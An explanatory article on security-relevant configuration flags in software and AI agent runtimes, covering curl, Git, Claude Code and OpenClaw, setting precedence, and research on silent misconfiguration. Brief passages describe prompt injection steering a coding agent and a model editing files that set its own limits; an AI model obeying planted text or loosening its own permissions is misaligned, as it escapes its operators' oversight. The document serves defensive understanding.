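# Security-relevant configuration flags in software and AI agent runtimes

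## What a security-relevant flag is and who can set it

Most software has settings that let people change its behaviour. Some of these settings can turn off a protection, such as a login requirement, a check on the machine at the other end of a connection, or a limit on the files a process may open. One of the best known is the `--insecure` option of curl, a program that transfers data to and from servers.

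When curl connects to an encrypted website, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a name. By default, curl checks that this name matches the host in the address and that a certificate authority from a stored list of trusted signers issued the certificate. If either check fails, curl stops with an error. The `--insecure` flag, or `-k` for short, makes curl skip these checks, so someone on the route between the two machines can pose as the server. The damage can outlast the transfer because curl stores some security information from servers for later connections. curl's documentation page *--insecure* warns that the option can make curl store and use such information from a malicious server.

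In curl's *TLS Certificate Verification*, the same developers advise against the option and tell readers never to skip verification in production. Many people skip it anyway. In February 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's author, searched GitHub for one way of disabling the check in programs that use curl's library. His *disabling cert checks* (2025) reports about 140,000 matching repositories, plus 153,000 matches for a second spelling. Some of these are harmless (the line may run only under certain conditions, for instance), but in a quick look he found many that really did disable the check, mostly through sloppiness.

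A security-relevant flag is any setting whose value can weaken or remove a protection. Programmers often use "flag" only for command-line options. The wider sense is more useful here because a line in a configuration file can disable a certificate check just as completely.

### The six forms

- A command-line flag, such as `--insecure`, is an option that someone types when starting a program. It lasts for one run, unless it ends up in a script.
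- An environment variable is a named value that a process inherits from whatever started it. Git, the program most developers use to record and exchange versions of source code, skips its certificate check if it finds a variable called `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY`. The Git command itself looks no different.
- A configuration-file key stays in force until somebody edits the file. Git's key for the certificate check is `http.sslVerify`, and it can apply to a single address: an example in the manual for Git 2.51 turns the check off for one host and leaves it on for all others.
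- A build-time option takes effect when someone compiles the program. On Windows, the curl tool can look for its file of trusted authorities in a series of directories, including the one the user happens to be working in. Since version 8.11.0, whoever builds curl can disable that search, and everyone who installs the result inherits the choice.
- A program can also fetch a value from its vendor's server. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting its Claude models work on a person's files and run commands, turns on some features this way. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, sessions on several subscription plans can start by default in "auto mode", where a classifier reviews actions in place of a person, but only if the program has fetched its feature flags.
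- A parameter of a single call affects one operation inside a program. In JavaScript, a developer can pass `rejectUnauthorized: false` when opening a connection, which disables certificate validation there. DeepSource, a code-analysis service, has a rule that warns about it.

The fetched value in Claude Code also shows how hard it can be to tell which settings are security-relevant. `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` is one of the variables that stop the fetching, so a person who sets it for privacy also makes the program ask more questions before acting. They could not tell this from the variable's name.

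### From default to effective value

A setting usually has more than one value. The developer supplies a default, and an administrator, a user and a project may then each supply their own. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages in the life of a setting: the user learns about the option from documentation or examples, the user sets it, the software reads and checks the value, and the value affects the program's functions, performance or security.

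Two terms describe what happens when several values compete. The scope of a value is the place it comes from, such as an organisation's policy, a user's file, a project's file or the command line. Precedence is the rule that decides which scope wins. Suppose Git has these three values for its certificate check:

```
built-in default           http.sslVerify = true
user's file                http.sslVerify = false
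one repository's file      http.sslVerify = true
```

Git reads the user's file before the repository's file and uses the last value it finds, so the check is on in that repository and off in any other that doesn't set its own value. This result is the effective value, which the program acts on after applying defaults, parsing and precedence. Someone who read only one of the three lines would misjudge the setting about half the time.

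Programs differ in whose settings take precedence. Git reads the system-wide file first, so a user's or repository's file can override what an administrator set there. In Claude Code, administrators can deploy managed settings that users and projects cannot override. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks the sources from strongest to weakest as managed settings, settings passed on the command line, a person's private file for one project, the project's shared file, and the person's general file. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* notes a few exceptions, where a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

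A project's shared file outranks a person's general file in that order, and the shared file may arrive with someone else's code. Both programs limit what such a file can do. Git applies certain options only when they come from the system-wide file, the user's file or the command scope (the `-c` option and a set of environment variables). Claude Code ignores a setting in a project file that would start a session with approval prompts bypassed, although before version 2.1.257 it accepted that value from any file.

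When several files list permitted actions, Claude Code normally merges the lists instead of choosing one, so a low-precedence file can still add a permission.

Environment variables are often outside this order. Claude Code has no fixed rank for them. `ANTHROPIC_MODEL` overrides the corresponding key in any file, while `ANTHROPIC_DEFAULT_MODEL` applies only if no file sets that key. In Git, `GIT_SSL_NO_VERIFY` can override `http.sslVerify`, so setting it in the example above would turn the check off even in the repository whose own file turns it on.

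Setting that variable to `false` would also turn the check off, because Git looks only at whether the variable exists and doesn't parse its value, that is, convert the text into true or false. Patel (2022), in *BUG*, reported to Git's developers that Git behaved the same whether the value was `true` or `false`. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, responded the same day with a change to the manual, which had mentioned the variable without describing it (Hamano, 2022, *environ*). Several Claude Code variables, including `DISABLE_TELEMETRY`, follow a similar rule. Setting one to `0` switches on the behaviour it names, and only an empty value or removing the variable switches it off.

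A program does not always report that it has rejected or replaced a value. Liu and colleagues note that software sometimes substitutes a default for a missing or invalid setting, and they found insufficient feedback messages in 112 of the 772 configuration problems they studied. They collected those problems from forums, mailing lists and issue trackers, where people go when something has visibly failed. The collection probably contains few cases of disabled certificate checks, because disabling the check makes connections succeed and people seldom seek help as a result.

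Some programs let people inspect the resulting configuration. Git can print each value with the file and scope it came from. Claude Code's `/status` command lists the settings files it has loaded, but doesn't show which file supplied each key.

### Where an AI model comes in

An AI model by itself only produces output such as text. To act on a computer, it needs an agent runtime such as Claude Code, a program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and enforces limits on them. The runtime sends the model a person's request and descriptions of the available tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model responds with a tool call, which is a proposal to use one tool with particular inputs. The runtime checks the tool call against its rules, then refuses it, runs it, or shows an approval prompt, which is a request for a person's permission to run it. If the tool call runs,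 the runtime sends the result back to the model, which proposes the next step.

A sandbox is an enforced limit on the files, network and system functions a process can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that permission modes determine whether a tool call runs and whether a person sees a prompt first, while a sandbox restricts what the command can reach once it is running. If a person approves a harmful command by mistake, the sandbox may still limit the harm.

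Each protection can have its own switch. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` removes nearly all the prompts, though a few actions still need approval in every mode. Anthropic tells users to combine it with a container, a virtual machine or another boundary around the whole program. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not enough, because it covers only shell commands and the processes they start, not file-editing tools, add-on tool servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session).

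Anthropic also publishes a separate wrapper that runs the whole program inside a sandbox. The wrapper controls network access with an allowlist, which permits only what it lists, so the operator names the domains a session needs. For writing to files, the wrapper adds a denylist, which forbids what it lists and permits everything else. A path on the denylist stays blocked even if another rule allows it. The wrapper refuses to start if its settings file exists but is empty or invalid. This is called failing closed, which means refusing when a case is unknown or a check cannot be completed. If the file is missing, the wrapper starts with strict built-in limits, and Anthropic cautions users not to take a clean start as proof that their settings loaded.

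Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. For example, a sentence that a stranger planted in a project's documentation might lead a coding agent to propose a command its user never wanted.

### Developer, administrator, user and model

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the software and has the right to decide its settings. On a private laptop, the operator and the user are usually the same person. In a company, the operator is the company itself, which leaves some decisions to its staff.

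The developer of a program decides which flags exist, their defaults and at which scopes they can be set. Developers who build on somebody else's library also set its flags for users who never see them. Stenberg cites a vulnerability, published in 2024, in which Google's Nest home devices made some requests with libcurl's certificate verification disabled, and owners had no configuration file where they could check the setting.

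An administrator sets flags for many machines at once, through managed settings or a system-wide file. A user sets them by typing an option or editing a file, but may also change the configuration without noticing. For example, when a Claude Code user answers an approval prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program writes a permanent permission into that user's private settings file for the project.

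In an AI agent runtime, the model may also be able to change security-relevant flags, even though it isn't the operator and nobody has authorized it to choose its own limits. It proposes actions on the same computer that stores the settings, and a tool that can edit source code can often edit a configuration file as well. A line in such a file looks the same whoever wrote it. To treat the model's edits differently from the user's, the runtime has to enforce the distinction before the edit happens or restrict which files it accepts settings from.

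### Document, gate or remove

Documenting a flag lets people learn what it does. For example, Hamano's addition to the Git manual explained that `false` disables the check, without changing how the switch worked. Documentation won't stop a program, or a person in a hurry, from setting the flag.

A gate is a condition that must be met before a flag can take effect. It determines who may turn off a protection and under what circumstances. For example, a gate in Claude Code on Linux and macOS prevents it from starting with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` under the root account, which has unrestricted rights over the machine. The word "dangerously" in the option's name only documents the risk. Gates matter most for break-glass switches, which disable a protection in an emergency or during repairs, because operators need these switches to work then and stay off the rest of the time.

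Whether a switch can be removed depends on whether the software needs it. Curl's library once offered a middle setting for its check of the server's name, which printed a warning about a mismatch but allowed the connection. Stenberg calls it "a silly mode to offer", and the developers removed it in December 2012. The switch that disables the check entirely is harder to remove. A developer who commented on Stenberg's post worked on an embedded device that had no store of trusted certificates and no way to upload one. Customers still needed the device to connect to internal servers, so the ability to turn both checks off was one reason the developer used curl. The device now lets customers load a certificate, but they must opt in.

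Even after developers remove a switch, they may leave an inert key, which the program recognises but ignores, so that old configuration files still load.

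## Why the number of switches keeps growing

Developers add settings much faster than they remove them. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) measured this in server software by comparing the official manuals of successive releases of the Apache web server, the MySQL database, Hadoop (which spreads data processing over many machines) and a commercial storage system from an unnamed company.

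| Software | Settings at the time of the study | Added per release | Removed per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | 412 | 13.65 | 1.87 |
| Apache | 587 | 5.19 | 0.61 |
| MySQL | 461 | 2.54 | 0.53 |
| Hadoop | 312 | 4.14 | 0.39 |

The storage system has the highest rates partly because its releases are further apart. MapReduce, the part of Hadoop that runs processing jobs, grew from 17 settings in April 2006 to 173 in October 2013.

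### How many settings people use

To find out whether anyone needed all these settings, Xu and colleagues obtained the configurations of every customer running one version of the storage system. A support system had recorded the settings of these many thousands of customers every week from June 2012 to December 2013. As a check, the researchers also collected 168 Apache and 260 MySQL configuration files from forums and mailing lists.

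Most settings had few users. Depending on the software, only 6.1% to 16.7% of settings had been changed from their defaults by a majority of users. In the storage system, 54.1% of settings had each been changed by fewer than 1% of customers, and 23.3% had not been changed by anyone.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the company could hide or remove 51.9% of the storage system's settings while affecting fewer than 1% of customers. The choice matters a lot for security because a hidden setting still works for anyone who knows its name. Hiding settings shortens the manual without reducing the number of ways to turn off a protection.

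The researchers also examined 620 user-reported configuration problems. In 17.3% to 48.5% of them, depending on the software, users couldn't find the right setting or work out how to set it. Among faulty configurations where the report included the user's settings, 17.5% to 53.3% of cases came from keeping a default that didn't suit the system. Very few of those cases involved rarely used settings. Unused settings may cause harm mainly by making the important ones harder to find, though the study couldn't test whether a program with fewer settings produces fewer errors.

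This evidence is from 2015 and covers server software, whose users are mostly administrators. It leaves out settings that the manuals don't mention and doesn't separate security settings from the rest. The last limit matters because popularity is a poor guide to whether a security-relevant flag should exist. Almost nobody should be using a break-glass switch on an ordinary day, and the option to disable certificate checks is popular despite being dangerous.

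### Why developers add switches

Developers often make a value configurable because they aren't sure what it should be. Xu and colleagues reproduce a discussion among Hadoop developers about a number that affects only the system's internals. One developer didn't know what value to choose and suggested "making it configurable". Another argued that this would spare anyone who did want to change it from recompiling the program. The researchers searched the project's mailing lists and Google, and surveyed 15 Hadoop users at their university, but found no one who had set it.

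Claude Code has a setting with a similarly uncertain default. Its model can start subagents, helper sessions that each take on part of a task, and these can start their own subagents. `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH` limits the number of layers. According to Anthropic, the default was one layer in versions 2.1.217 and 2.1.218, then three from 2.1.219. Users can change the limit but can't remove it.

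Switches are also often added for compatibility, so that people can keep a program's old behaviour when an update changes it. Since version 2.1.223, Claude Code has merged the environment variables from an organisation's different sources of managed settings. `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_ADMIN_ENV_UNION` restores the earlier rule, under which only the highest-priority source counts. If an administrator used a lower-priority source to set a protective variable, this switch turns that protection off.

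Programs also have to work on machines that somebody else configured. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has an "execution policy" that blocks scripts by default on some Windows installations. Claude Code bypasses this policy for the commands it starts, so that scripts run. Users who want the policy to apply have to set `CLAUDE_CODE_POWERSHELL_RESPECT_EXECUTION_POLICY`. The bypass can't override a policy that an administrator imposes through Group Policy, Windows' central management system.

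Some switches exist for testing. Claude can stop to ask the user a question about the task, and by default it waits for an answer. In an automated test nobody is there to answer, so `CLAUDE_AFK_TIMEOUT_MS` makes the session continue after a set time. Anthropic describes the variable as an override for demos and automated tests, but it works in everyone's copy. It even overrides an ordinary setting of `never`. Someone who tries to turn the timeout off by entering `0` gets the opposite result, because the question then closes immediately. (These questions are separate from approval prompts, which the variable doesn't control.)

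Developers also use switches to release features in stages. In Claude Code versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.206, for example, people using Claude through certain third-party cloud services, such as Amazon Bedrock, had to set `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_AUTO_MODE` to `1` before they could use auto mode. Auto mode is now available by default on all of those services, and the variable no longer has any effect. Administrators who kept auto mode unavailable by leaving the variable unset now need another way to block it.

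### Why few switches disappear

Xu and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why developers remove settings slowly. Developers worry about breaking existing configurations, and they may not know enough about a setting someone else introduced to feel confident deleting it.

Developers also have more incentive to add switches than to remove them. Adding one takes a few lines of code and rarely upsets anyone, while removing one can break a script the developer has never seen. The storage company could at least check its weekly records to see who would be affected. Without such records, a developer can't tell an abandoned setting from one that a few customers depend on.

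Removing a switch can also leave an inert key behind. Anthropic's table of environment variables still lists at least five described as removed or without effect. One of them, `CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENTS_PER_SESSION`, used to cap the total number of subagents in a session but has had no effect since version 2.1.224. A configuration file that sets it to 10 appears to impose a limit but doesn't. Old names can also remain in use. Claude Code accepts `DISABLE_BUG_COMMAND` as another name for `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND`, so a reviewer who searches for only one could miss the setting.

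Apache's rates show where this leads if nothing changes:

```
net growth per release     5.19 − 0.61 = 4.58
after 20 releases          587 + (20 × 4.58) ≈ 679 settings
releases needed to double  587 ÷ 4.58 ≈ 128
```

To keep the total constant, Apache's developers would have had to remove settings about eight and a half times as fast as they did. If they had stopped adding settings and kept removing them at the old rate, they would have needed about 960 releases to remove all 587. This is only a linear extrapolation from a historical average, and it doesn't predict how many settings Apache has today.

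### Why testing can't keep up

Each independent on/off switch doubles the number of possible configurations, so n switches give 2^n combinations. Ten switches give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. If each test took one minute, testing every combination of twenty switches one after another would take about two years.

If all of Apache's net growth consisted of independent on/off switches, each release would multiply the number of combinations by 2^4.58, or about 24. In practice, many settings take a number instead of on or off, which increases the total, while others have an effect only when another setting is on, which reduces the number of distinct behaviours. Still, Xu and colleagues consider exhaustive testing infeasible and point to earlier research on testing a selection of typical values or important combinations.

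A selection of combinations can miss the one in which a protection fails. People can easily get even a single pair wrong, as two of Claude Code's variables illustrate. `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` removes passwords and other credentials from the environment of the commands that Claude Code starts. `CLAUDE_CODE_SCRIPT_CAPS` limits how often a particular script can run in one session, but according to Anthropic, it applies only when the first variable is set.

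| Credential removal | Script limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not set | Not set | Commands inherit credentials, and scripts can run any number of times |
| Not set | Set | The same, because the limit doesn't apply |
| Set | Not set | Commands don't inherit credentials, and scripts can run any number of times |
| Set | Set | Commands don't inherit credentials, and the limit applies |

Someone who sets only the script limit therefore has no limit.

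### How many switches an agent runtime has

Anthropic's alphabetical table of Claude Code's environment variables has 282 rows from `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` to `DISABLE_LOGOUT_COMMAND` in a copy from 20 September 2026. The length of the page suggests roughly 350 rows in total. The newest version mentioned in those 282 rows is 2.1.257.

A count of switches goes out of date quickly. The user handbook *Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026) lists version 2.1.241 on 23 August 2026 and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, an average of one version number a day.

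Many of the table's 282 rows list the earliest version that supports the variable. In more than 40 rows, that version is 2.1.200 or later. Only two rows describe a variable that stopped working over the same range of versions. The imbalance between additions and removals looks even greater than Apache's, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic may have deleted the rows of other retired variables.

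The table's 282 rows are not an exact count of switches. About ten describe values that Claude Code sets itself, such as its own process number, to pass information to the commands it starts. The table also leaves out many switches, including command-line flags and the settings-file keys that Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists separately. Adding those to the total would count some switches twice, because several variables have an equivalent key or flag.

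Third-party counts of Claude Code's environment variables differ widely. *Settings Best Practice*, a community guide, gave "170+" for version 2.1.97, while brewpirate's unofficial reference, *Environment Variables*, lists 509 for version 2.1.100. Claude Code can't have gained more than 300 variables in three version numbers, so the two counts must cover different things. The community guide covers the options for configuring Claude Code. The longer list is meant to include every variable the program recognises, and many of those belong to other software. These include 58 that help Claude Code detect which cloud platform or automated build service it is running on, and 31 for matters such as system paths and language.

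The longer list may also draw on code that Anthropic never meant to publish. Its author doesn't explain how they compiled it, but one heading is for variables "missing from source", which suggests a comparison with the program's source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on 30 March 2026 with a file that let people reconstruct the original code, more than 512,000 lines of it. Anthropic called this a packaging mistake caused by human error and withdrew the release, but copies had already spread.

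Counts based on source code can include names the vendor never documented, some of which may be useless outside the company. *Inside Claude Code* reports that several unannounced features were behind build-time flags, which Anthropic had set to false in the published program. Users can't turn those features on by setting a variable.

A documented count can also rise without any new switches. By version 2.1.159, the total in the community guide *Settings Best Practice* had reached "200+". An editor's note with that edition marks `DISABLE_AUTO_COMPACT` as unverified because Anthropic's page didn't list it. Anthropic's September table does list it, so at least part of the growth in these totals comes from documenting switches that already existed.

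Most of the variables have no bearing on security. They control things like scrolling speed, syntax colours, timeouts and how long a screen reader has to speak the first line. Twenty rows in Anthropic's table only choose, name or describe models for the selection menu and its shortcuts. The unofficial list of 509 has only five under "Security & Sandboxing", but this undercounts the security-relevant flags, because the list puts certificate settings under "Networking" and a way to bypass a trusted-device check under "OAuth & Login". Soldani's handbook of about 240 pages has a two-page appendix for the settings and variables "of security consequence".

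## How a single setting turns a protection off

Most security-relevant flags weaken a protection by making the program skip a check, accept connections without authentication, widen a sandbox, send data to a different address, or suppress a warning.

### Skipping a check

The simplest switch puts a condition around a check. For the name on a certificate, the code amounts to this:

```
if verify_name is on:
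    compare the certificate's name with the host
    if they differ, stop with an error
send the data
```

If `verify_name` is off, the program goes straight to the last line, which it also reaches after a successful check. Nothing later in the code distinguishes a connection that passed the check from one that skipped it.

According to curl's documentation, setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to 0 in curl's library lets a connection succeed regardless of the name in the server's certificate. A separate option, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, controls whether the library checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate.

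Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested how programs other than web browsers handled these checks. They diverted each program's connections to their own server, which presented three certificates that the program should have refused. Two were self-signed, not issued by a certificate authority, and one of those also had the wrong name. The third was genuine but belonged to an unrelated domain. Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries and the American bank Chase's Android app were among the programs that accepted a bad certificate and sent their data.

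The underlying encryption libraries were mostly correct, but the developers using them had misunderstood the options. At the time, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` took a number from 0 to 2, and only 2, the default, required the name on the certificate to match the server's. Amazon's developers tried to turn the check on by setting the option to `true`, which silently became 1 and disabled the check.

PayPal's developers made the same mistake while fixing an earlier one. Their library had set both options to `false`, and on 27 April 2012 they released a version that set both to `true`. This restored the signature check but not the name check, so anyone with a genuine certificate for any domain could still pose as PayPal.

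Other developers disabled the checks on purpose. Georgiev and colleagues quote a reader who was thankful for a tutorial on how to do this: "You solved my biggest problem in the project." Chase's app replaced the standard checking code with a version that checked at most the certificate's dates. The app still contained a call to the real check, but on a line that could never run. The researchers suspect that somebody added a temporary workaround during development and forgot to remove it. They advise developers to give a test program its own list of trusted certificates so that they don't need to disable the check for testing.

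Amazon and PayPal had set curl's name-check option to 1, a middle setting that curl's developers removed in December 2012. After that, setting the option to 1 returned an error and left the existing value in place. Since version 7.66.0, released in 2019, 1 has meant the same as 2, so Amazon's line of code would now turn the name check on.

Developers still disable checks. Georgiev and colleagues called curl's interface "almost perversely bad", but Stenberg, in *disabling cert checks*, rejects the idea that it caused the problem. When he repeated one of his GitHub searches a year later, the matches had risen from 153,000 to about 181,000, although some of the increase may reflect more code on GitHub. He also lists vulnerabilities from 2024 in TCPDF, a library for making PDF files, and Collabora Online, an office suite that runs in a browser. The two sides are partly talking about different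 failures, since a clearer option prevents Amazon's accident but can't stop a developer from writing `false` to get rid of an error message.

More recent tests have had similar results. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) examined 40 household devices that exchanged certificates with servers when they reconnected. It substituted other certificates and concluded that many such devices validate certificates insecurely. Network traffic alone can't show whether a flag or faulty code was the cause. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, has categories for validation code that is empty, code that checks only dates, and code that catches a validation error and continues. A reviewer who read only an app's settings would find none of these flaws.

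### Dropping authentication

A server often has a setting for how clients must identify themselves. The server uses this value to choose the code that checks each request. If the value is `none`, the server accepts requests without credentials.

OpenClaw, an agent runtime that people can reach through chat services such as Slack and Telegram, has a setting like this for its central server, the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the Gateway can require a token or a password, or rely on another program, a trusted proxy, to identify the user. It can also run without authentication. On a private connection in that mode, an HTTP request that doesn't ask for narrower permissions gets the operator's normal ones. (An older switch for skipping device authentication is now an inert key.)

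Authentication can also be worthless even when the setting names a method. In trusted-proxy mode, the Gateway accepts the user identity sent from any address on a list. If an operator makes that list too broad, a stranger at a listed address may be able to impersonate another user.

Liu and colleagues cite a misconfigured Microsoft cloud email server that left the data of 20,600 accounts exposed without password protection in February 2023.

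### Widening a sandbox

A setting can also leave a sandbox running but widen its access, by adding entries to the list of folders, network addresses or other resources that the agent runtime opens to processes inside. The runtime reads this list when it builds the sandbox. The setting's value may come from a file, a command line or, in some runtimes, the model's own tool call.

OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a container managed by Docker, a widely used program for isolating software. Docker can make a folder on the host machine visible inside a container, and OpenClaw's `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources` setting permits such folders from outside the usual area. If an operator turns this setting on and adds a folder of passwords, the agent's commands can read the passwords from inside the container.

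The sandbox is on in both cases, so an operator can't learn what it permits just by checking that it is on. OpenClaw accepts this key in the defaults for all agents as well as for a single agent, so one line can make several sandboxes more permissive.

### Redirecting traffic

Programs that depend on an online service often let people change the service's address. Claude Code sends model requests to the address in `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` if that variable is set, and to Anthropic's own address otherwise. Companies use the variable to route requests through a gateway they control. If the address belongs to somebody else, that party receives the conversation, including any source code the model has read.

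Encryption and the certificate check don't help when a setting has changed the address. The check compares the certificate with the host in the new address, so an attacker's server can pass it with a valid certificate for its own name.

Anthropic says that since version 2.1.196, Claude Code disables Remote Control, a feature for steering a session from another device, when the variable points to a different host. The user may notice this but could easily mistake it for an unrelated fault. Claude Code ignores any value that a project's files set for another address, `BETA_TRACING_ENDPOINT`, which can receive detailed records of a session's contents.

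### Silencing logs and alerts

OpenClaw has an audit command that reports dangerous flags somebody has enabled. An operator who has accepted a particular risk can suppress the finding. The audit then moves any finding that matches a suppression from the active list to a separate one. The flag stays enabled, but somebody who reads only the active list won't see it.

OpenClaw keeps one notice in the active list as long as any suppressions exist, so the reader at least knows to look for what was suppressed.

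An alert can also be missing because nobody wrote one. The audit's documented list of dangerous flags has six entries, and the switch for external folders in the Docker sandbox isn't among them. Another part of the audit may cover it, but an operator can't tell whether it does from an empty result under this heading.

### Why the written value can mislead

To predict what any of these switches will do, a reader needs to know how the program interprets the value. The same `0` has different effects on different Claude Code variables:

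| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` | Turns telemetry off |
| `DO_NOT_TRACK=0` | Leaves telemetry on |
| `CLAUDE_SUBAGENT_BG_SHELL_MAX_MS=0` | Applies the default limit of 60 minutes to a subagent's background commands, instead of removing the limit |

`DISABLE_TELEMETRY` and `DO_NOT_TRACK` do the same thing when set to `1`. They differ at `0` because Claude Code parses the value of `DO_NOT_TRACK`, while `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` is one of six variables that Anthropic lists as taking effect whenever they are set, whatever their value.

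Claude Code's variables can also be hard to check because people can set them either in their shell, the program where they type commands, or in a settings file. With a few exceptions, the file's value replaces the shell's. Someone who prints a variable in the shell could therefore see a value that Claude Code doesn't use.

Suppose a company's shell profile turns off Claude Code's nonessential network traffic, which includes automatic updates. A user who wants updates, and the security fixes that come with them, adds a line to their settings file:

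```
shell profile    CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC=1
settings file    "CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC": "0"
```

The user reasons that the file overrides the shell, so the value is `0` and "disable" is off. The first half is right. But this variable also acts on presence alone, and `0` is a non-empty value, so the updates stay off. The obvious repairs don't all work either:

| Change to the settings file | Value at the next launch | Automatic updates |
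|---|---|---|
| Keep `"0"` | `0`, from the file | Off |
| Replace it with `"false"` | `false`, from the file | Off |
| Delete the line | `1`, from the shell | Off |
| Replace it with `""` | Empty, from the file | On, if no other setting blocks them |

A program may also use a different number from the one that was set. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code could read `1e6`, a common way to write one million, as 1. It still silently raises any lower value for one of its connection timeouts to five minutes.

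A program can also alter a value after reading it correctly. In *Who is in Charge here?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 705 of the 3,523 settings in the default configuration files of ten large systems, including MySQL and the Apache web server, and traced them through the source code. Only 33.6% took effect independently. The programs compared or combined the rest with constants that developers had chosen or with variables that depended on things like the current workload.

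One example is a MySQL setting for how much old data to clear in one batch. The default is 300, but in one place the code lowers any value above 20 to 20, because the developers feared that larger batches would delay shutdown. Users get 20 there whether they keep the default or double it. In another case, MySQL's developers replaced the user's limit on waiting for a lock with one year, without telling users.

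Luo and colleagues found that the software explicitly informed users about these interactions in only 15.3% of cases. They studied performance and reliability rather than security, so the 66.4% may not hold for security-relevant flags. An on/off switch for a certificate check can be used in fewer calculations than a numeric setting such as batch size. Limits and timeouts that protect a system are more like the settings they studied.

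A corrected setting may have no effect until the software restarts. Of the 240 Java settings that interacted with other values, only 7 could change while the program was running. OpenClaw's Gateway also needs a restart after a change of authentication method, so an operator who has just added a password requirement to the configuration file may still be running a server without one.

A setting can turn off a protection even when nobody chose its value. Georgiev and colleagues found an example in an iPhone app for managing servers at Rackspace, a cloud company. The app's underlying framework included an on-screen switch for certificate validation, but the app never displayed it. The programming language gave the unused switch an initial value of 0. The framework treated the 0 as a choice to ignore certificate errors and overrode a lower-level library's default, which was to validate certificates.

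### When two tolerable settings combine

Someone who knows every effective value can still miss a danger by assessing the settings one at a time. A small server might have two settings, `listen` and `auth`. If `listen` is `127.0.0.1`, the server accepts connections only from the same machine, while `0.0.0.0` makes it accept them on all of the machine's network addresses.

| `listen` | `auth` | Who can use the server |
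|---|---|---|
| `127.0.0.1` | `password` | Local programs that have the password |
| `127.0.0.1` | `none` | Any program on the machine |
| `0.0.0.0` | `password` | Anyone who can reach the machine and has the password |
| `0.0.0.0` | `none` | Anyone who can reach the machine |

A developer might reasonably turn off the password on a laptop that nobody else uses. Months later, a colleague might change the address so that a phone can connect, which would also be reasonable if the password were still on. Each edit changes one line, and a reviewer who sees only that line has no reason to object.

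A program has to test both values together to catch the unsafe combination. OpenClaw's Gateway does this at startup, and it does not run if its address accepts connections from other machines and nobody has configured authentication.

If an operator leaves the address out of the file, the Gateway accepts only local connections on an ordinary machine, but listens on all addresses when it detects that it is running in a container. Moving an unchanged file to a container can therefore change the setup from the second row of the table to the fourth.

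A third component, a reverse proxy, can also make the setup in the second row unsafe. A reverse proxy forwards requests from the network, and operators sometimes run one on the same machine as the server. Every forwarded request then appears to come from a local program. When authentication is off, the Gateway rejects connections from an unlisted proxy if they carry the extra headers that proxies normally add.

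Georgiev and colleagues found conflicting settings in ZenCart, an open-source shopping cart. Its code for receiving PayPal's payment notices turned off the check on the certificate's signature but set the name check to its strictest value. Without the signature check, anyone could have signed a certificate with the matching name, so the name check gave no protection even though its setting looks safe by itself.

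### Why these failures stay silent

In ordinary use, a program behaves the same whether a protection is on or off. A payment still reaches PayPal if the library doesn't check PayPal's certificate, because the real server's certificate would have passed the check. The connection is still encrypted, but curl's documentation warns that disabling verification lets an attacker intercept the traffic "without you knowing it".

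By contrast, if someone mistakenly makes a check too strict, connections fail and users complain at once. Turning the check off is often the quickest way to satisfy them.

Research on configuration errors has also overlooked settings that silently turn off a protection. Liu and colleagues reviewed the literature from 2003 to 2024 and found that researchers had shifted their attention from visibly incorrect behaviour towards silent problems. But the review's main example is poor performance, which users eventually notice. A missing certificate check may have no noticeable effect until someone exploits it, and perhaps not even then.

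Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem either. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that developers had obviously never tested many of the broken programs with any certificate except the intended server's. A test of a protection has to include something the program should refuse, such as a certificate with the wrong name or, for the small server with two settings, a request from another machine without a password.

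## Documenting the switches and finding the undocumented ones

Testers can check whether a switch turns off a protection only if they know the switch exists. Manuals often describe a setting in one line, and they leave some settings out.

### What an entry should contain

A useful entry for a security-relevant flag lists the protection the flag affects, its default, its accepted values, who can set it, how it interacts with other settings, a safer alternative, an owner and a removal date.

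Readers can easily guess wrong about which values a flag accepts and how flags interact. In Claude Code, for example, they might misread `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` or not realize that the script limit depends on a second variable.

A safer alternative gives people another way to solve the problem that led them to the flag. For example, if someone's connection fails because their company signs its own certificates, they need to know how to add the company to the list of trusted authorities. Otherwise they'll probably disable certificate checking.

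The owner decides whether the flag should still exist, and the removal date prompts someone to raise the question. Without a named owner, later developers may be reluctant to delete a flag they didn't add.

One example is OpenClaw's key `gateway.controlUi.dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback`, which affects the Gateway's browser control panel. When a page contacts a server, the browser can attach the page's origin, the address of the site it came from. If the Gateway accepts connections from other machines, the operator needs to configure which origins may use the control panel. The key lets the Gateway fall back on the Host header instead, in which the browser names the server it is trying to reach.

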